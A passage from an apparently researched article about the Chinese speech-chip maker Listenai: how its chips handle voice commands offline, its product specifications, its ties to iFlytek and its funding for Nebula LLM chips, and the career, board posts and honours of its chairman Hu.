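1. Two microphones pick up the sound. It reaches one slightly before the other, and the chip uses the delay to work out where the speaker is standing. If the microphones are 5 cm apart, the delay is at most about 0.15 milliseconds.
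2. The chip filters out the noise of the fan. Listenai claims a reduction of 30 decibels, which leaves a thousandth of the noise's power.
3. It subtracts the hood's own message from the recording. This is easier than removing other noise because the chip has a copy of what the hood is playing.
4. It adjusts the volume, so that a voice across the room is about as loud as one nearby.
5. A neural network checks for the wake word, the name that tells the hood to start listening. The chip then compares the next words with a stored list of commands.
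6. The control program turns the matching command into a signal to the fan.
7. The hood confirms the change aloud.

None of this needs an internet connection. But the hood can only follow commands on its list, so it could not answer a question such as how long to boil an egg. For open-ended requests, Listenai sells a module that connects to iFlytek's cloud service.

The slides compare three of the early speech chips:

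| | C3101 | C3201 | C4203 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microphones | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wake words recognised | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Commands, at most | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Removes the device's own sound | no | no | yes |
| Power use | 0.3 watts | 0.3 watts | 0.65 watts |
| Intended for | Ordinary living rooms and bedrooms | Noisy living rooms and bedrooms | Also kitchens, bathrooms, meeting rooms and shops |

Listenai also claims at most one false alarm in 72 hours. At those rates, if someone called it 20 times a day, a hood with the C4203 would fail to respond about once a day and would activate by mistake up to ten times a month. These are the seller's figures, and performance in a real kitchen could well be worse.

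### A company built around iFlytek's software

Listenai was founded in April 2020 with registered capital of 100 million yuan. By its own account, its staff included core members of iFlytek's former business group for connected devices. It also inherited the CSK4002 chip, which had come out in October 2019, six months before the company was founded.

Hu became chairman of Listenai about 17 months after it was founded. Huaan Securities reported his appointment in September 2021, citing the Hefei High-tech Zone management committee's official WeChat account. HKUST calls him "chairman/founding partner" of a dozen consumer technology companies without naming them, so it is unclear whether he helped start Listenai, and the dated evidence supports only the title of chairman.

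In its early years Listenai depended heavily on iFlytek. In its slides, it describes iFlytek's algorithms, brand and market as the foundation of the business. It designed its chips only for iFlytek's algorithms, so it didn't have to make them work well with other software. It advertised a speech synthesis chip by citing the fourteen Blizzard wins, which it credited to iFlytek's technology. When SunnyCase set up the CSK6 kit in December 2022, the installer still came from the servers of iFLYOS, iFlytek's platform for connected devices.

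This dependence doesn't mean that iFlytek controlled Listenai. Huaan called Listenai an important partner in iFlytek's strategy of combining cloud services, devices and chips. Hu also became Listenai's chairman just as he left iFlytek's subsidiaries, which suggests that Listenai was not one of them. How much of Listenai Hu, iFlytek or anyone else owns is unconfirmed.

By 2026 Listenai was presenting itself as more independent. RFID世界网's *累计出货1.5亿片，年底推大模型AI芯片，这家芯片公司拿下近5亿融资* (2026) describes it as one of the few firms in its field that develop both chips and algorithms. The change could reflect new technology, new marketing or both.

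### Sales, funding and a new kind of chip

Listenai had shipped more than 150 million chips by July 2026 and had 23 models, according to RFID世界网. Its customers included the appliance makers Haier, Midea and Hisense, China's three big telecoms operators, the electronics brand Anker and the education company New Oriental. 程 said it had shipped more than 100 million chips and described two lines of business, first speech chips for appliances and later vision chips for products such as scanning pens, action cameras and smart door locks.

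The sales figure shows that manufacturers trust the chips enough to build them into ordinary products, but not that the company makes money, because each appliance chip sells for little. There is less evidence of the chips being used in cars than in appliances. Huaan and RFID世界网 both list cars among Listenai's markets, but none of the customers RFID世界网 names is a carmaker.

In July 2026 the company announced that it had raised nearly 500 million yuan in a B round, typically a start-up's second large round of funding. State investment platforms from Anhui and Hefei led the round. State-backed companies had also provided most of the cash for iFlytek in 1999. Reports differ on whether iFlytek took part. 东方财富网's *聆思科技完成近5亿元B轮融资* (2026) lists iFlytek's venture arm, 讯飞创投, among the investors. 钛媒体's *聆思科技完成近5亿元B轮融资*, published the same day, and RFID世界网 list 科讯创投 instead. Both names resemble iFlytek's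 Chinese name, 科大讯飞, so they may refer to the same investor or to related ones.

Most of the money is for Nebula, a series of chips meant to run large language models inside robots, laptops, cars and homes. Listenai planned to release the first one at the end of 2026.

Running a language model is much harder for a small chip than handling a list of 200 commands. The chip first processes the whole request at once, which takes a burst of calculation. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it generally has to read the model's parameters from memory again. A model with 3 billion parameters at half a byte each takes up 1.5 gigabytes, so writing 100 tokens a second means reading 150 gigabytes a second. If the memory can deliver only 50 gigabytes a second, the chip will write about 33 tokens a second, however fast it calculates.

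Listenai's solution is to stack memory in layers, which shortens the path between memory and processor. Han Chaoyang (韩超阳), its vice president for marketing, told 程 that this would provide five to ten times the bandwidth of the memory normally used in mobile devices. In the example above, five times the bandwidth would raise the limit to about 167 tokens a second.

The company's targets for Nebula, set before the chip was finished, are more than 100 tokens a second, ten times the computing speed of mainstream general-purpose AI chips, and support for models ten times as large. The token rate is hard to judge without knowing the model's size, because a model ten times larger would run at only a tenth of the rate with the same memory.

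### Why Hu moved into chips

An interview with Hu appeared in English as China AI Tech News' *AI technology innovation* (2021), two weeks after iFlytek announced his resignation. He said that AI had moved from concept to implementation over the previous two years, and that pure concepts were getting less publicity than in 2016 and 2017. He said people were now asking how AI would affect life and business, and whether it would become an industry "through hardware or services".

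The clearest statement of his motive is in the introduction to the interview rather than in his answer. According to the introduction, he moved into hardware to try to strengthen China's AI industry as a whole. iFlytek gave a similar reason for his departure, so the introduction adds little independent support.

Hu's later remarks make the move look more like a continuation than a change of direction. In 2023, two years after leaving iFlytek, he still spoke of "our" speech recognition. He told Guiyang Net that the company had turned its research into a business partly by selling technology to partners and putting its speech recognition into embedded devices (products with a small computer inside). Listenai does much the same with chips.

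Hu may also have wanted a company to lead, which Listenai gave him, as he had not managed a division at iFlytek since March 2019. This is only an inference from the timing, and he has not given it as a reason.

### Investments, boards and professorships

According to his HKUST profile, Hu has "incubated and invested in" more than 40 technology companies, including some of China's most prominent in computer vision, AI and graphics chips, toy and service robots, and portable power supplies. HKUST does not name the companies, so the total remains unconfirmed. It also does not specify how many received Hu's own money, how many he helped in other ways, or whether the count includes companies he backed on iFlytek's behalf. Hu chaired or ran nine companies as executive director at the end of 2020, but these posts do not prove that he personally invested in them.

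His other known posts are easier to list than to date:

| Post | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chairman, Listenai | From September 2021 | Huaan |
| General manager, Listenai | Unconfirmed | Zonebourse |
| Independent director, Baishan Cloud | From September 2018 | Zonebourse |
| Vice chairman, Anhui Jinjianqiao Medical Technology | Unconfirmed | Zonebourse |
| Adjunct professor and doctoral supervisor, USTC | Unconfirmed | HKUST |
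| Adjunct professor, HKUST's Guangzhou campus | Unconfirmed | HKUST |

The board seats come from a profile on Zonebourse, a French stock-market data site, and no company filing confirms them. Zonebourse gives the right month for Hu's departure from iFlytek, but it lists Listenai, a chip company, as a packaged software company, so its details should be treated with some caution. It also lists Hu as Listenai's general manager, which would mean he runs the company day to day as well as chairing its board. The profile is undated, so it does not show whether he still held either post in 2026.

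Baishan Cloud (白山云) is a company in Guizhou province that speeds up the delivery of online content and detects security threats. If the date is right, Hu joined its board three years before he left iFlytek, so the seat was not part of his new career. It also doesn't suggest that he invested in Baishan, because an independent director is supposed to oversee a company's managers without financial or other ties that could affect his judgement. He may have left by now, because independent directors of listed Chinese companies can serve only six years in a row. But Zonebourse lists Baishan as a private company, so the limit may not have applied. Jinjianqiao makes medical equipment and health supplies.

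An adjunct professor teaches or advises part-time, usually alongside a main job elsewhere. The Guangzhou campus opened in September 2022, so Hu almost certainly took up his post there after leaving iFlytek. His post at USTC, where he trained, could be older. It also involves supervising doctoral students, which keeps him connected to research there.

### Honours

HKUST counts more than 25 honours and awards for Hu's work in speech technology and AI, again without naming any. Guiyang Net names two that he received personally: a place among the ten most influential "science and technology innovation figures" (十大科技创新人物) of 2016 and the title "most beautiful science and technology worker" (最美科技工作者) in 2020. "Most beautiful" is a common phrase in Chinese awards for role models and does not refer to looks.

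No notice from an awarding body confirms either honour, and Guiyang Net does not say who gave them or for what work. This matters most for the 2020 title, because there are national and provincial awards of that name, and a provincial one would carry less weight.

The evidence for the 2001 and 2002 science prizes is stronger, because iFlytek listed them in its prospectus, where false statements can bring legal penalties. But Hu shared these prizes and the Blizzard and NIST results with colleagues, so none counts as a personal honour.
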